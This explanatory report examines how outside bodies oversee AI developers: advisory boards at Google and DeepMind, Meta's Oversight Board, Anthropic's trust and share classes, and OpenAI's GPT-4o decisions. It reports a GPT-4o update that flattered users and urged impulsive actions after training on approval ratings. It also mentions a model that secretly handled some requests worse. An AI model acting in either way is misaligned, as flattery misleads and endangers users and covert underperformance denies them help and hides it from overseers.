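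A council of 100 is rather small for measuring public opinion. Its margin of error is nearly 10 points, and if 55% of Americans favoured one constitution over another, about one randomly drawn council in seven would have a majority for the other. Frazier would presumably answer that the members' job is to study the options, not to mirror a poll. In that case, much depends on who prepares the options and teaches the members about them. Experts from government and industry would compile the members' training material, and the developers would supply some of the constitutions. Because the council could only choose among submissions and not draft its own, it could find that all the well-developed ones share a feature it dislikes.

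Many people with demanding jobs or small children would also turn down a two-year appointment, and the organisers would have to replace them with people who had more time or a keener interest in AI. Good pay and a legal right to return to one's job would help, but a shorter task would help more. This is one advantage of Meta's format.

The proposal also leaves out many decisions that developers now make in private, because a constitution governs a model's behaviour but not its release, withdrawal or internal use.

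### Heavy users and people who never use the product

Critics of user representation object that users are not the public, and that the most devoted users drown out the rest. Figures from EVE Online support the second objection. In one election with 30,814 votes, CCP Games reported that the players who took part had an average log-on time of just over 178 days. In the record election, women cast 3.51% of the votes but made up 5.11% of the players. A chatbot company that set up an elected council should expect a similar imbalance, with many members who use the product for hours a day and few who use it twice a month to write a letter.

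For some decisions, that bias is not a fault. The #Keep4o campaigners, who wanted GPT-4o brought back, were not typical ChatGPT users, but they had more to lose from its withdrawal than people who never noticed it was gone. Giving everyone equal weight would let the indifferent majority outweigh them.

With sampling, a developer can hear from heavy users without letting them dominate the result. Suppose they make up 1% of a chatbot's users. A random sample of 1,000 would include only about ten of them, and the margin of error for that group would be 31 points, too wide to be useful. A sample of 300 heavy users and 700 others would reduce that margin to below 6 points. The developer can then report the two groups separately and give heavy users a combined weight of 1% in any overall figure. Since the developer holds the list of accounts and has an interest in the result, an outside auditor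 should draw the sample. Facebook had an auditor confirm the count in its 2012 votes.

A sample of users can't represent people who never use the product, however carefully the auditor draws it. Before releasing a model that could harm non-users, such as one that is good at breaking into computer networks, the developer would have to sample the general population, as Frazier's council does for the United States. Members of the public can say how much risk they would accept in exchange for a better chatbot, but the developer needs people who understand network security to establish how large the risk is.

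## How external advisory boards are designed

A developer can use an external advisory board to bring in expertise it needs, such as knowledge of network security or drug interactions. The board's power to change a decision depends largely on rules the developer writes before the first meeting. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) sort those rules into five choices: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its membership, how it makes decisions, and its resources. Proposals from 2025 mostly add detail to parts of this framework.

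### What the board may look at

Schuett and colleagues list six jobs an advisory board could do: advise the directors, oversee releases and publications, help to assess the risks of particular models, review the company's overall risk management, interpret its ethical principles, or receive reports from whistleblowers. Overseeing releases brings a board closest to a decision, because the company can still stop the release. Interpreting the principles affects many decisions, but only if the company takes them seriously. Whistleblowers can tell the board things that management would not have volunteered.

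Suppose the developer in the medication example also has an advisory board of ten pharmacists, doctors and safety researchers. If the board advises only on request, the developer can ask it about the wording of the refusal message and nothing else. If the board's charter covers every major change to health answers, the developer bypasses the board by launching the restriction without consulting it. A board that sets its own agenda can take up the drug checks even when the developer calls the change routine, provided somebody tells the board about the change.

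Giving a board more responsibility does not always improve safety. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company's own teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect the board to do it. A part-time board that can only skim the test results would then leave the company with weaker checks than it had before.

### Insiders and outsiders

A company can staff a board with its own employees or with outsiders. Employees know more. Someone on an internal committee might have heard from a colleague that the company imposed the medication restriction because it feared lawsuits, whereas an outside pharmacist sees only the slides that the product team prepared. But the employee's promotion may depend on the executive whose launch they oppose, and senior management can disband an internal committee at any time.

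Outsiders can object more freely than employees because their careers are elsewhere. An external board can also be a separate legal body with a contract that binds the company, which is very hard to arrange for a committee of employees. It could serve several developers and so build up expertise. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to bind themselves this strongly. Many advisory boards are just individuals invited by the company, with no separate body that could enforce anything.

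*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes an oversight board for companies' internal use of unreleased models, one of the most secretive kinds of decision they make. It favors independent experts over employees as board members because they have fewer conflicts of interest and may be more willing to start an inquiry. But outsiders know the least about internal use, so they would depend heavily on what staff were required to report to them.

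Companies can combine outside advisers with internal staff. *SCOR* (2025), a framework for responsible AI, cites the software company SAP, whose external ethics advisory board works alongside an internal ethics committee. Schuett and colleagues suggest letting some board members attend project meetings and inviting engineers to board meetings. Either practice should help outsiders ask better questions, though members who spend years among the staff may come to think like them.

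Not every developer has a body of either sort. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the documents in which AI companies explain how they manage severe risks. Half the marks for oversight depend on having a governing body other than the board of directors, and at least one company scored zero because its framework did not mention one.

### Who picks the members: Google's council of 2019

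The company's directors or a formation committee usually appoint the first members. The same body can appoint later members, or the board can choose them itself. Schuett and colleagues favour having a formation committee choose the first members and the board choose later ones, because a company that fills every vacancy can gradually change a board's direction. They would allow removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and never because of a member's views on a case.

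Term length matters for a similar reason. A member with a one-year term that the company may renew has a motive to avoid annoying the company, and a single long term would remove that motive.

A board can fail over its first appointments, as Google's did. On 26 March 2019 Google announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Piper (2019), in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*, reported that it was to meet four times that year and consider questions such as military uses of AI and algorithms that treat groups differently. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council amid complaints* (2019) describes what followed. Four days after the announcement Alessandro Acquisti, another of the eight, said that he had declined the invitation.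 The next day Google employees started a petition to remove James over her statements about transgender people, and almost 2,500 signed it. Google abolished the council on 4 April, before it had met.

Accounts from two members of Google's advisory board suggest that it was formed hastily. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford, had not known who the other members would be. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at Bath, had expected Google to defend its choice or correct it, and was dismayed that it did neither. A formation committee could at least have shown candidates the full list and published its reasons.

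A rule about appointments might not have prevented the dispute over James. Bryson thought there was at least a slight chance that including her was the least bad option for a council that wanted influence around the world, while the petitioners thought her views disqualified her from advising on technology that affects transgender people. No appointment rule can settle that disagreement, but a company has to settle it before it announces the names. Under the removal rule that Schuett and colleagues recommend, Google could hardly have dismissed James for opinions she already held when it invited her. Most boards of this kind have 10 to 20 members. Google's council was smaller, which made matters worse, because one refusal and one contested member amounted to a quarter of it.

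### Meetings, votes and publication: DeepMind's ethics board

Voting rules can decide whether a board is able to object at all. Suppose the ten-member board may oppose the medication restriction only if two thirds of all its members agree. An objection then needs seven votes, so four members can prevent it by abstaining or staying away. If the rules instead require a quorum of six and a majority of those present, four votes can be enough to object.

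The right to call a meeting is just as important. Schuett and colleagues point out that a board that can hold extra meetings only at the company's request cannot respond to emergencies. Quarterly meetings, which Google planned for its council, are also too infrequent for a developer that may change its chatbot several times between them.

A company can agree to follow the board's votes, as Meta does with its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts. A milder rule would let the directors override the board only by a majority at least as large as the board's own. If eight of the ten advisers opposed the medication restriction, 80% of the directors would have to vote for it. Without such an agreement, the board has to rely on customers, employees or shareholders to put pressure on the company after its members publish their advice or resign. This can work only if outsiders know that the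 board exists, who sits on it and what it advised.

Outsiders knew little about the ethics board at DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in January 2014. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor, told The Guardian for its article *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* that, to the best of his knowledge, Google had not made the highest offer, and that DeepMind chose it partly because it promised a neutral ethics and safety board. In January 2016, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that the board had convened, that it was "an internal board", and that its purpose for the time being was to educate its members. Three years after the sale, DeepMind still would not say who the members were or what they discussed.

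Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* reported in 2019 that the two companies had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. According to an anonymous source, it gave the ethics board control of any artificial general intelligence (AI able to do any intellectual task a person can) that DeepMind created. Another source said that all three of DeepMind's founders sat on the board. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement. If the sources were right, the board had far more formal power than Google's council, but over a technology that did not yet exist. Mustafa Suleyman, one of the founders, confirmed in 2017 that the board dealt with this long-term question, according to Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups*. The board therefore offered no obvious check on what DeepMind was doing at the time.

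DeepMind never published a list of the board's members. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, a May 2021 article, says the membership had always been unclear. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google had rejected DeepMind's request for more independence and that a different body, Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, would oversee DeepMind's future work. Senior Google executives made up most of that council. Outsiders could not tell whether the earlier board had objected or whether it still existed.

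DeepMind had a reason to be cautious. *Book review*, a review of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, quotes his account of a safety board meeting at Elon Musk's company SpaceX. According to Mallaby, Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans at the meeting, then used them to double-cross Hassabis when OpenAI was founded as a rival. That is a good reason to keep potential competitors off a board and some of its papers confidential, but it does not explain why the members' names had to be secret.

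Hodson thought that Hassabis had another source of power over Google, the loyalty of researchers who might otherwise leave. Such influence lasts only while the person keeps both the job and the researchers' loyalty. On 5 August 2026, Hassabis and Google announced that he would step down as chief executive and become chairman, according to Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026).

### Money and information: the reviewers of DeepMind Health

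A board also needs money, mainly to pay its members and hire its own experts. Schuett and colleagues think unpaid service is reasonable only for boards with a light workload. But a company that pays a board directly can threaten to stop, so they prefer indirect payment, such as through a trust that the company funds several years ahead. The company may also withhold facts, delay them or bury them in long documents, so the board has to compare what management says with what auditors and employees say.

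DeepMind's health division, which built an app called Streams to alert hospital staff to patients with kidney injuries, gave its outside reviewers unusual independence. In 2016 it appointed nine of them, from medicine, politics and technology. According to their second annual report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2018), they signed no non-disclosure agreements and chose their own subjects. They could hire any expert they liked at DeepMind's expense, and they obtained a legal opinion and a security audit this way. DeepMind required only an annual report from them.

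The reviewers' work led to changes at DeepMind. Their audit found minor security weaknesses, which DeepMind dealt with. In 2017 they criticised the lack of public engagement, and a year later they said this area had changed most. The reviewers were not the only cause, because the day before their first report, the UK's data protection regulator had ruled that a London hospital broke the law by giving DeepMind patients' records. That ruling would also have encouraged DeepMind to make such changes.

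Other terms were weaker. The reviewers at first worked unpaid to show their independence, but as the work grew more complex they decided this could not last and proposed £6,157 a year each. They agreed to one-year appointments and to give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report. The chair and a DeepMind representative would nominate new members, but DeepMind's Head of Applied AI had the final say. Suleyman ran the applied arm and had set up the health division, so the reviewers' seats depended on someone whose work they were reviewing.

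One reviewer, Mike Bracken, left in December 2017. Hodson's sources say that he considered the panel window-dressing, and that Suleyman scoffed when Bracken asked for the powers of a non-executive director, an outside member of a company's board. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. Julian Huppert, who chaired the panel, replied that its governance was "more radical" than Bracken expected because members could speak openly. Both men had a point, since the reviewers could tell the public what they found but lacked a non-executive director's vote. Such a director can also demand documents, but must keep the company's secrets.

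In June 2018 DeepMind Health's review panel asked how the division could keep its promises if Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, ordered it to break them. The panel recommended finding ways to make the division's commitments survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owners. Five months later DeepMind announced that the division would move to Google. Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App* reports that DeepMind said the panel was too focused on the UK and "unlikely to be the right structure" for an international business. By April 2019 Google was disbanding the panel. Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* adds that members had questioned their access to information and the power of their recommendations. Medical Device Network reported that Google had no plans to create a similar panel or to continue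 DeepMind's practice of publishing its contracts with hospitals.

The reviewers had identified the danger precisely but could do nothing about it. Although they were free to criticise any decision DeepMind Health made, no contract protected their panel from a decision by the owner.

### Should a board only advise?

Most external boards can only advise, and there are decent reasons for this. Companies will accept advisory boards, but Schuett and colleagues expect many to oppose a board with binding powers, and a developer that refuses a strong board may well end up with none. Advisers may also be told more. A product team that wants help can show an unfinished plan to people who cannot stop it, while a team facing a possible veto would probably wait until it had polished the plan and lawyers had checked the slides, when there may be little left to change.

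The argument that companies are more candid with boards that have no vote is weaker than it looks. DeepMind Health opened its work to reviewers who were free to publish what they learned, and the risk of publication should worry a company at least as much as a board's vote. Hassabis's trouble with Musk and Hoffman came from their rival interests rather than from any power the board had over DeepMind.

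The more serious objection is that an advisory board depends on the company's goodwill when the two disagree. The company can ignore confidential advice without consequences and still mention the board in its publicity. Ignoring public advice may have consequences, but the company can abolish the board, as Google did twice within a few months.

A developer could answer much of this objection without giving up the final decision. It could sign a contract that guarantees the board a fixed term, a budget paid in advance, and the right to call its own meetings and to publish after a few days' notice. It could also promise to consult the board before any reorganisation that would end its work. Google could still have taken over DeepMind Health under such a contract, but the reviewers would have had a right to be heard first and to report afterwards on whether DeepMind's promises were kept.

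## Boards with formal power over the company

An advisory board can only advise, even if a contract makes it hard to abolish. Meta's Oversight Board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have more power. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has promised to obey the board's rulings on individual posts, and Anthropic has given the trust the right to elect directors. But neither body can make its company consult it about most decisions that affect users.

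### How Meta's Oversight Board works

Facebook (now Meta) launched the Board in 2019 after several crises, and the Board took its first cases in 2020. The company put $130 million into an irrevocable trust and added $150 million in 2022. The trust funds a separate company, which employs the Board's staff and pays its members. Members can serve up to three terms of three years each. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for a decision about content. DeepMind's health reviewers had one-year appointments and no such protection.

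Meta's funding of the Oversight Board is irrevocable only once Meta has handed the money over. In 2025, Meta was committed to giving at least $35 million a year until 2027, and the Board depends on Meta to renew that commitment. Meta can't punish the Board for a ruling by taking money back, but it could let the Board run out of funds.

The Board's strongest power is over individual posts. Users who have lost an appeal at Meta can appeal to the Board, and Meta can refer cases too. The Board chooses which cases to hear and checks Meta's decision against the company's rules and international human rights law. Meta must follow the Board's ruling on whether to restore or remove the post, unless doing so would break the law. This duty rests on a charter that Meta wrote, and a user probably couldn't enforce it in court.

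The Board can add policy recommendations to a ruling. Meta must respond to these publicly, normally within 60 days, but may reject them. In 2023, the Board reviewed a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. Meta obeyed the order to remove the video but rejected the recommendation to suspend his accounts for at least six months.

The Board can write a policy advisory opinion on a question that does not arise from a particular post, but only if Meta asks for one. Meta must answer this too but need not follow it. Meta can also withdraw its request. In 2022, it cited safety concerns when it withdrew a request for guidance on content about the war in Ukraine.

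*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026), by Board members Yoshino and Lemos, reports that the Board has made more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations wholly or in part. That would be about 225 changes, far more than any of the purely advisory boards at Google or DeepMind achieved. But the figure combines full and partial adoption, and it counts a clearer translation of a rule the same as a reform of how Meta treats celebrities. A company can also reach a high percentage by accepting the proposals that require little of it and refusing the demanding ones. An independent count would have to check what Meta did after each promise and how much it mattered.

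The Board's recommendations matter more to most users than its rulings. Users submitted more than a million appeals in 2021 alone, but the Board has decided only about three cases a month since its first decisions in January 2021, so almost nobody who appeals will get a ruling. The Board can help the rest only by persuading Meta to change its rules, and Meta can reject those recommendations.

### Meta rewrites its rules

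Meta's policy changes of 7 January 2025 showed how wide that gap is. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would replace outside fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes, a system in which users write short corrections that appear once people who usually disagree rate them as helpful. Meta also relaxed its rules on hateful conduct, allowing users, for example, to call people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation.

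Meta did not consult the Board about any of this, as Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant'* notes. This broke no rule, because the charter gives the Board no right to advance notice of policy changes. The Board at first welcomed the new approach to fact-checking, but was much more critical in its first decisions since the changes, published on 23 April 2025. It found that Meta had acted hastily, departed from its normal procedure and published nothing to show that it had assessed the effects on human rights. It asked Meta to carry out such an assessment and report on progress every six months.

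In the same batch of decisions, the Board ordered Meta to remove three nine-month-old posts about the riots in Britain in the summer of 2024. Meta had to comply with that order, but the Board could only ask it to examine rules that apply to billions of people.

Later that year Meta did consult the Board about extending Community Notes to other countries. Meta's *Community Notes PAO* records that the Board accepted the request on 19 November 2025. The Board issued its opinion, of about 15,000 words, on 26 March 2026. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* concludes that notes could improve online discussion if they appeared quickly and in large enough numbers, with safeguards against manipulation. It also identifies significant risks in repressive states, in some elections, and during crises and conflicts. According to Tech Policy Press' *Oversight Board Flags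 Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*, the Board also made the broader criticism that the design may be unsuitable as a platform's main tool against misinformation even in the best circumstances.

Meta asked the Board only which factors to consider when deciding which countries to leave out. According to VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation*, the Board made no recommendation on whether extending the system was wise. Haringey had limited its residents' say in the same way. Still, Meta asked before the expansion, when it could still change its plan, so the Board had a better chance to influence that question than it had in January 2025. Just Security's *The Meta Oversight Board's Advisory Opinion on Global Community Notes Rollout*, whose authors had given evidence to the Board, called the opinion a landmark. The opinion is thorough, but Meta remains free to reject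 it.

### Anthropic's trust and the power to elect directors

Anthropic's trust has power over the people who oversee the company's decisions, but no say over individual decisions. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors, who appoint and supervise the chief executive. In 2023 Anthropic created a special class of stock, Class T, which carries the right to elect and remove some of the directors, and gave it to a trust with five trustees who have no financial interest in the company. The number of directors the trust could elect would grow as time passed and the company raised money, until the trust chose a majority.

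The trust has the same purpose as Anthropic, the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. In April 2026 the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, as a director, and by July the trust's appointees held a majority of the board.

The trust also has two rights to information. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the arrangement for Anthropic, describe them in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The company must give the trustees advance notice of certain actions that may materially affect its business or organisation. The trustees can also request any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse some requests, for example to protect confidential customer data or to avoid a clearly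 unreasonable amount of work.

These rights fall short of consultation, because the company doesn't have to keep its plan open to change or consider the trustees' views on it. The lawyers do describe a duty to consult, but it falls on the trustees, who must consult the company on certain key matters and consider the views of its directors and chief executive before appointing a new trustee. The lawyers mention no duty on Anthropic to consult the trustees before it releases a model.

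Suppose Anthropic plans to release a model that the trustees consider too dangerous. It may not have to notify them, since a release does not necessarily alter the business. If they hear of the plan anyway, they can ask for the test results and discuss them with the directors they elected. But directors have legal duties to the company and must use their own judgment, so they may disagree with the trustees. The trustees can't overrule management themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the company's stock market filing expressly denies them authority over daily management and strategy. They also can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains.

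Their last resort is to remove the directors and elect others who will stop the release. Finding replacements could easily take longer than launching the model, so the threat of removal is more useful in long disputes, such as one about how much Anthropic spends on safety, than for a decision due next week.

### What changed when Anthropic went public

Anthropic reorganised its voting rights before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes the five classes of stock in the October filing.

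| Class | Who holds it | Share in profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | No | 50.1% on general matters, including the directors the trust does not choose |
| T | The trust (one share) | No | The trust's directors, and generally nothing else |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Limited matters |
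| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires it |

Issuing more stock cannot dilute the founders' 50.1% voting share. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The 50.1% share lapses once their holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

The new structure also weakens the trust's hold on the board. The original plan gave it three of five directors. According to La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the trust now elects three of seven, and the other shareholders, in practice the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but it can appoint or remove that person only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

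The trust is therefore sure of three votes in seven. If the two groups of directors disagreed about a release, the seventh director would decide. The trust still has real influence, because the founders can't fill the seventh seat without its nomination. The seventh director might be unusually independent, since neither side could remove them alone. But a committee that dislikes a nominee can keep refusing until the trust suggests someone more agreeable.

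Because the trust controls most board seats, Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempt it from having an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and one of its founders, on the committee. Her seat gives her a say over one of the trust's appointments.

Shareholders can also change the trust without its agreement. Anthropic's original rules required a sufficiently large supermajority, which was to rise as the trust gained power. thezvi, a newsletter that examined the October filing in detail, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Founders and employees may care more about Anthropic's mission than outside investors do, but they also build the models whose risks the trust is supposed to weigh.

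Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told the New York Times that the 2026 changes had "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally changing how Anthropic governs itself (reported in The Irish Times, *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*, 2026). His assessment seems fair if the changes are compared with 2023, when shareholders could already override the trust. The loss of a guaranteed majority matters more to anyone who hoped outsiders would have the final word on safety.

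### Should shareholders be able to remove the trust?

Fried favours an override, which Fried and Reiter (2026) call a "kill switch" in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. They argue that people with power to protect a company's mission may do too much as well as too little.

Fried and Reiter's main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted independent directors with the power to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 those directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that the licence of the company's Israeli partner would end. Boycotts, lawsuits and divestment by several American states followed. In 2022 Unilever gave the partner what it needed to sell the ice cream permanently, the opposite of what the directors had wanted. Fried and Reiter see a similar failure at OpenAI in November 2023, when its non-profit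 board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but reversed itself after about 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave.

These are only two cases, and in both the company or its staff defeated the board without a kill switch. Fried and Reiter reply that the switch works mainly as a deterrent, because trustees who know that investors can dismiss them will avoid such battles. That is probably true, and it benefits investors. But the same fear could stop trustees from opposing a release that really is too dangerous, and an outsider would see only that the trust had never objected.

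Fried and Reiter explain that, since OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation has appointed every director of the commercial company, and the Foundation's safety committee can block any of the company's actions on safety and security. This is a formal veto, which Anthropic's trust lacks. However, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so largely the same people approve the company's plans and decide whether to block them.

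### What Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to copy

Yoshino and Lemos think AI developers should set up bodies that decide specific questions and publish their reasons. They work for such a body, so they have an interest in recommending the model, though they admit that it is "far from perfect". In general, they ask for independent overseers from many parts of the world, standards that the company can't change whenever they become inconvenient, and openness about what the overseers decide and how the company responds.

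Their practical list is more demanding. It calls for irrevocable funding, a defined remit with a duty to act, and members from around the world who serve fixed, staggered terms and can be removed only for good cause. The body should also separate its binding decisions from its advice, and the company should respond publicly to both. Meta and Anthropic designed their bodies differently on several of these points.

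| Test | Oversight Board | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Secure funding | Meta cannot take back what it has paid, but decides whether to pay more | Trustees can call on the company's resources under an agreement |
| Secure terms | Three years, with no removal over content decisions | One year, after which the trustees vote again |
| Published reasons | Yes | Very little, according to Yoshino and Lemos |
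| Binding power | Individual posts | Three directors, and a seventh if the committee consents |
| Public answer to advice | Yes | None that Anthropic has described |

The trust does badly on openness. In July 2026 Yoshino and Lemos complained that its governing agreement was not public and that few people understood the shareholders' power to override the trust. Investors have since learned far more about that power and the trust's board seats from the October filing. Users cannot learn from it whether the trustees have ever questioned a release, or what Anthropic replied.

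Yoshino and Lemos also report an objection from Suzanne Nossel, another member of the Board, that nobody can enforce Anthropic's constitution for Claude and that it doesn't recognise users' rights. The trust does not solve this, since users who think Claude has broken its constitution can't complain to the trustees and get a ruling. A body like the Oversight Board could hear such complaints, but it would have to judge them against the constitution, and Anthropic would have to give up the freedom to rewrite it during a dispute.

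### Can a body that judges posts judge models?

The most serious doubt about copying the Board is that it reviews posts after Meta has acted on them, while AI companies make their most dangerous decisions before release. Yoshino and Lemos accept that moderating content differs from governing AI, but they consider the underlying problem the same because both give a private company great power over the public.

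A board overseeing an AI developer would work under very different conditions from Meta's Oversight Board. Members of the Oversight Board can read a post and the rule it may have broken. A model gives different answers to millions of people, and nobody can read them all in advance, so a board deciding on a release would have to predict the model's behaviour from tests that the developer mostly runs itself. Meta can also take down a post that the Board wrongly restored, but a developer can't take back weights it has published.

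Speed is another difficulty. The Board's normal limit for deciding a case is 90 days, and few developers would hold a finished model that long. In urgent cases it can decide within 30 days, which may be enough for a question about one post but is very little time to examine a new model without expert staff and direct access to it. The number of cases would not be a problem, since at three a month the Board could easily have reviewed every major update to GPT-4o.

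The events of January 2025 strengthen this objection. A rule about hateful conduct is much more like a model release than a single post is, because it applies to everybody at once and users can't appeal against the rule itself. The Board can only advise on such rules, so a developer that copied its design would be bound by its board's decisions on small questions but not on large ones such as model releases.

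Some decisions about AI do look like the Board's cases. A developer may close someone's account by mistake, or its chatbot may refuse a harmless question that the published rules allow it to answer. In the medication example, a patient could complain that the chatbot had refused to check two common drugs. The body could order the developer to correct that refusal and similar ones, and it would learn from such complaints where the rules fail. But it could act only on what users notice, and the users whose requests Claude Fable 5 secretly handled less well had no refusal to appeal.

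Release decisions need a body that sees the test results beforehand and can delay the launch while it studies them. Yoshino and Lemos's demands for secure funding, secure terms and published reasons would suit that body just as well. But it could not copy the power to delay a launch from the Oversight Board, because Meta has never given the Board the right to stop anything before it happens.

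## Consulting users before a model is released, changed or withdrawn

A developer can also consult people directly before it releases, changes or withdraws a model. OpenAI did very little of this for GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025. Fairly good records show whom it told and whom it asked before each of its four contested decisions about the model.

### Four decisions about GPT-4o

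On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT's users an updated GPT-4o that flattered them, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. It had asked its own expert testers, and some replied that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the automated tests looked good and users in the A/B test liked it, a decision the company described a week later as "the wrong call".

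Accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, cite three employees who said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. On either account, OpenAI overruled people it had consulted and relied on a poor measure instead. It had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, then judged the result by similar ratings.

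Asking ordinary users to compare a few answers would probably not have stopped OpenAI's update, since users in the A/B test preferred it. After the full release, many others complained within a weekend. Perhaps flattery that pleases users in one answer becomes tiresome over many. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking future launches, to announce even subtle updates, and in some cases to invite volunteers to try a version and comment before launch.

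On 7 August OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed eight older models, including GPT-4o, from the consumer version of ChatGPT. There is no sign that it asked users first, and it gave them no time to adapt. Willison (2025) explains in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that one aim was to get rid of a confusing menu of models. VentureBeat reported, however, that Enterprise subscribers kept the old models for the time being, and that OpenAI promised advance notice to developers who use its models through the API, the interface for other companies' software. The day after the launch, Altman told users on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers, but people with free accounts did not get it back. On 12 August he promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever withdrew the model.

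OpenAI announced the rerouting of sensitive messages in advance. Its post of 2 September, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), said that ChatGPT would soon send some conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". Physicians and a council of experts were advising the company on mental health, but the post did not invite users to comment. When the routing began later that month, it covered sensitive and emotional topics generally, not just acute distress. The Decoder described a user's tests in which harmless personal remarks and questions about the chatbot's persona also caused a switch. According to Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, subscribers could not turn the routing off. Users who had read the announcement and kept using ChatGPT had therefore agreed,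 at most, to a measure for emergencies.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help people had valued in GPT-4o, and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimated that this was about 100,000 people. According to a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima, it could be hundreds of thousands. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) objected that most of the people in OpenAI's calculation had free accounts and could not select GPT-4o. This was a fair objection, because if 5% of users subscribed, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice.

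According to the Journal's sources, OpenAI officials gave a further reason in internal meetings that the announcement left out. They said they had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move people to safer models. A California judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed somebody else. OpenAI says it consulted its expert council on how to support users attached to its models, but there is no report that it asked anyone outside the company whether to retire GPT-4o. As a consultation paper, the announcement would have failed the second Gunning criterion, because users could not respond to a safety argument that OpenAI had not shared with them.

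The campaigners also complained that 15 days was not "plenty of notice". They said developers had learned on 28 November, more than eleven weeks ahead, that the API would lose ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o in mid-February. In October, Altman had told users that GPT-4o would remain available to paying adults, at least for now.

### Losing a choice and losing a companion

Two studies have examined posts on X under the hashtag #Keep4o. One of them, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), covers 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025, when GPT-4o was withdrawn and then restored. Two researchers coded every post. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both.

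Lai then searched the posts for phrases about a loss of choice and for phrases that claimed rights, such as a right to consent or to have a say. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also claimed a right, compared with 14.9% of the others. The language of grief and friendship showed no such reliable difference. The link was strongest in the 31 posts with coercive words such as "forced", 16 of which claimed a right, compared with 6 of the 41 posts that described the lost choice explicitly but less harshly.

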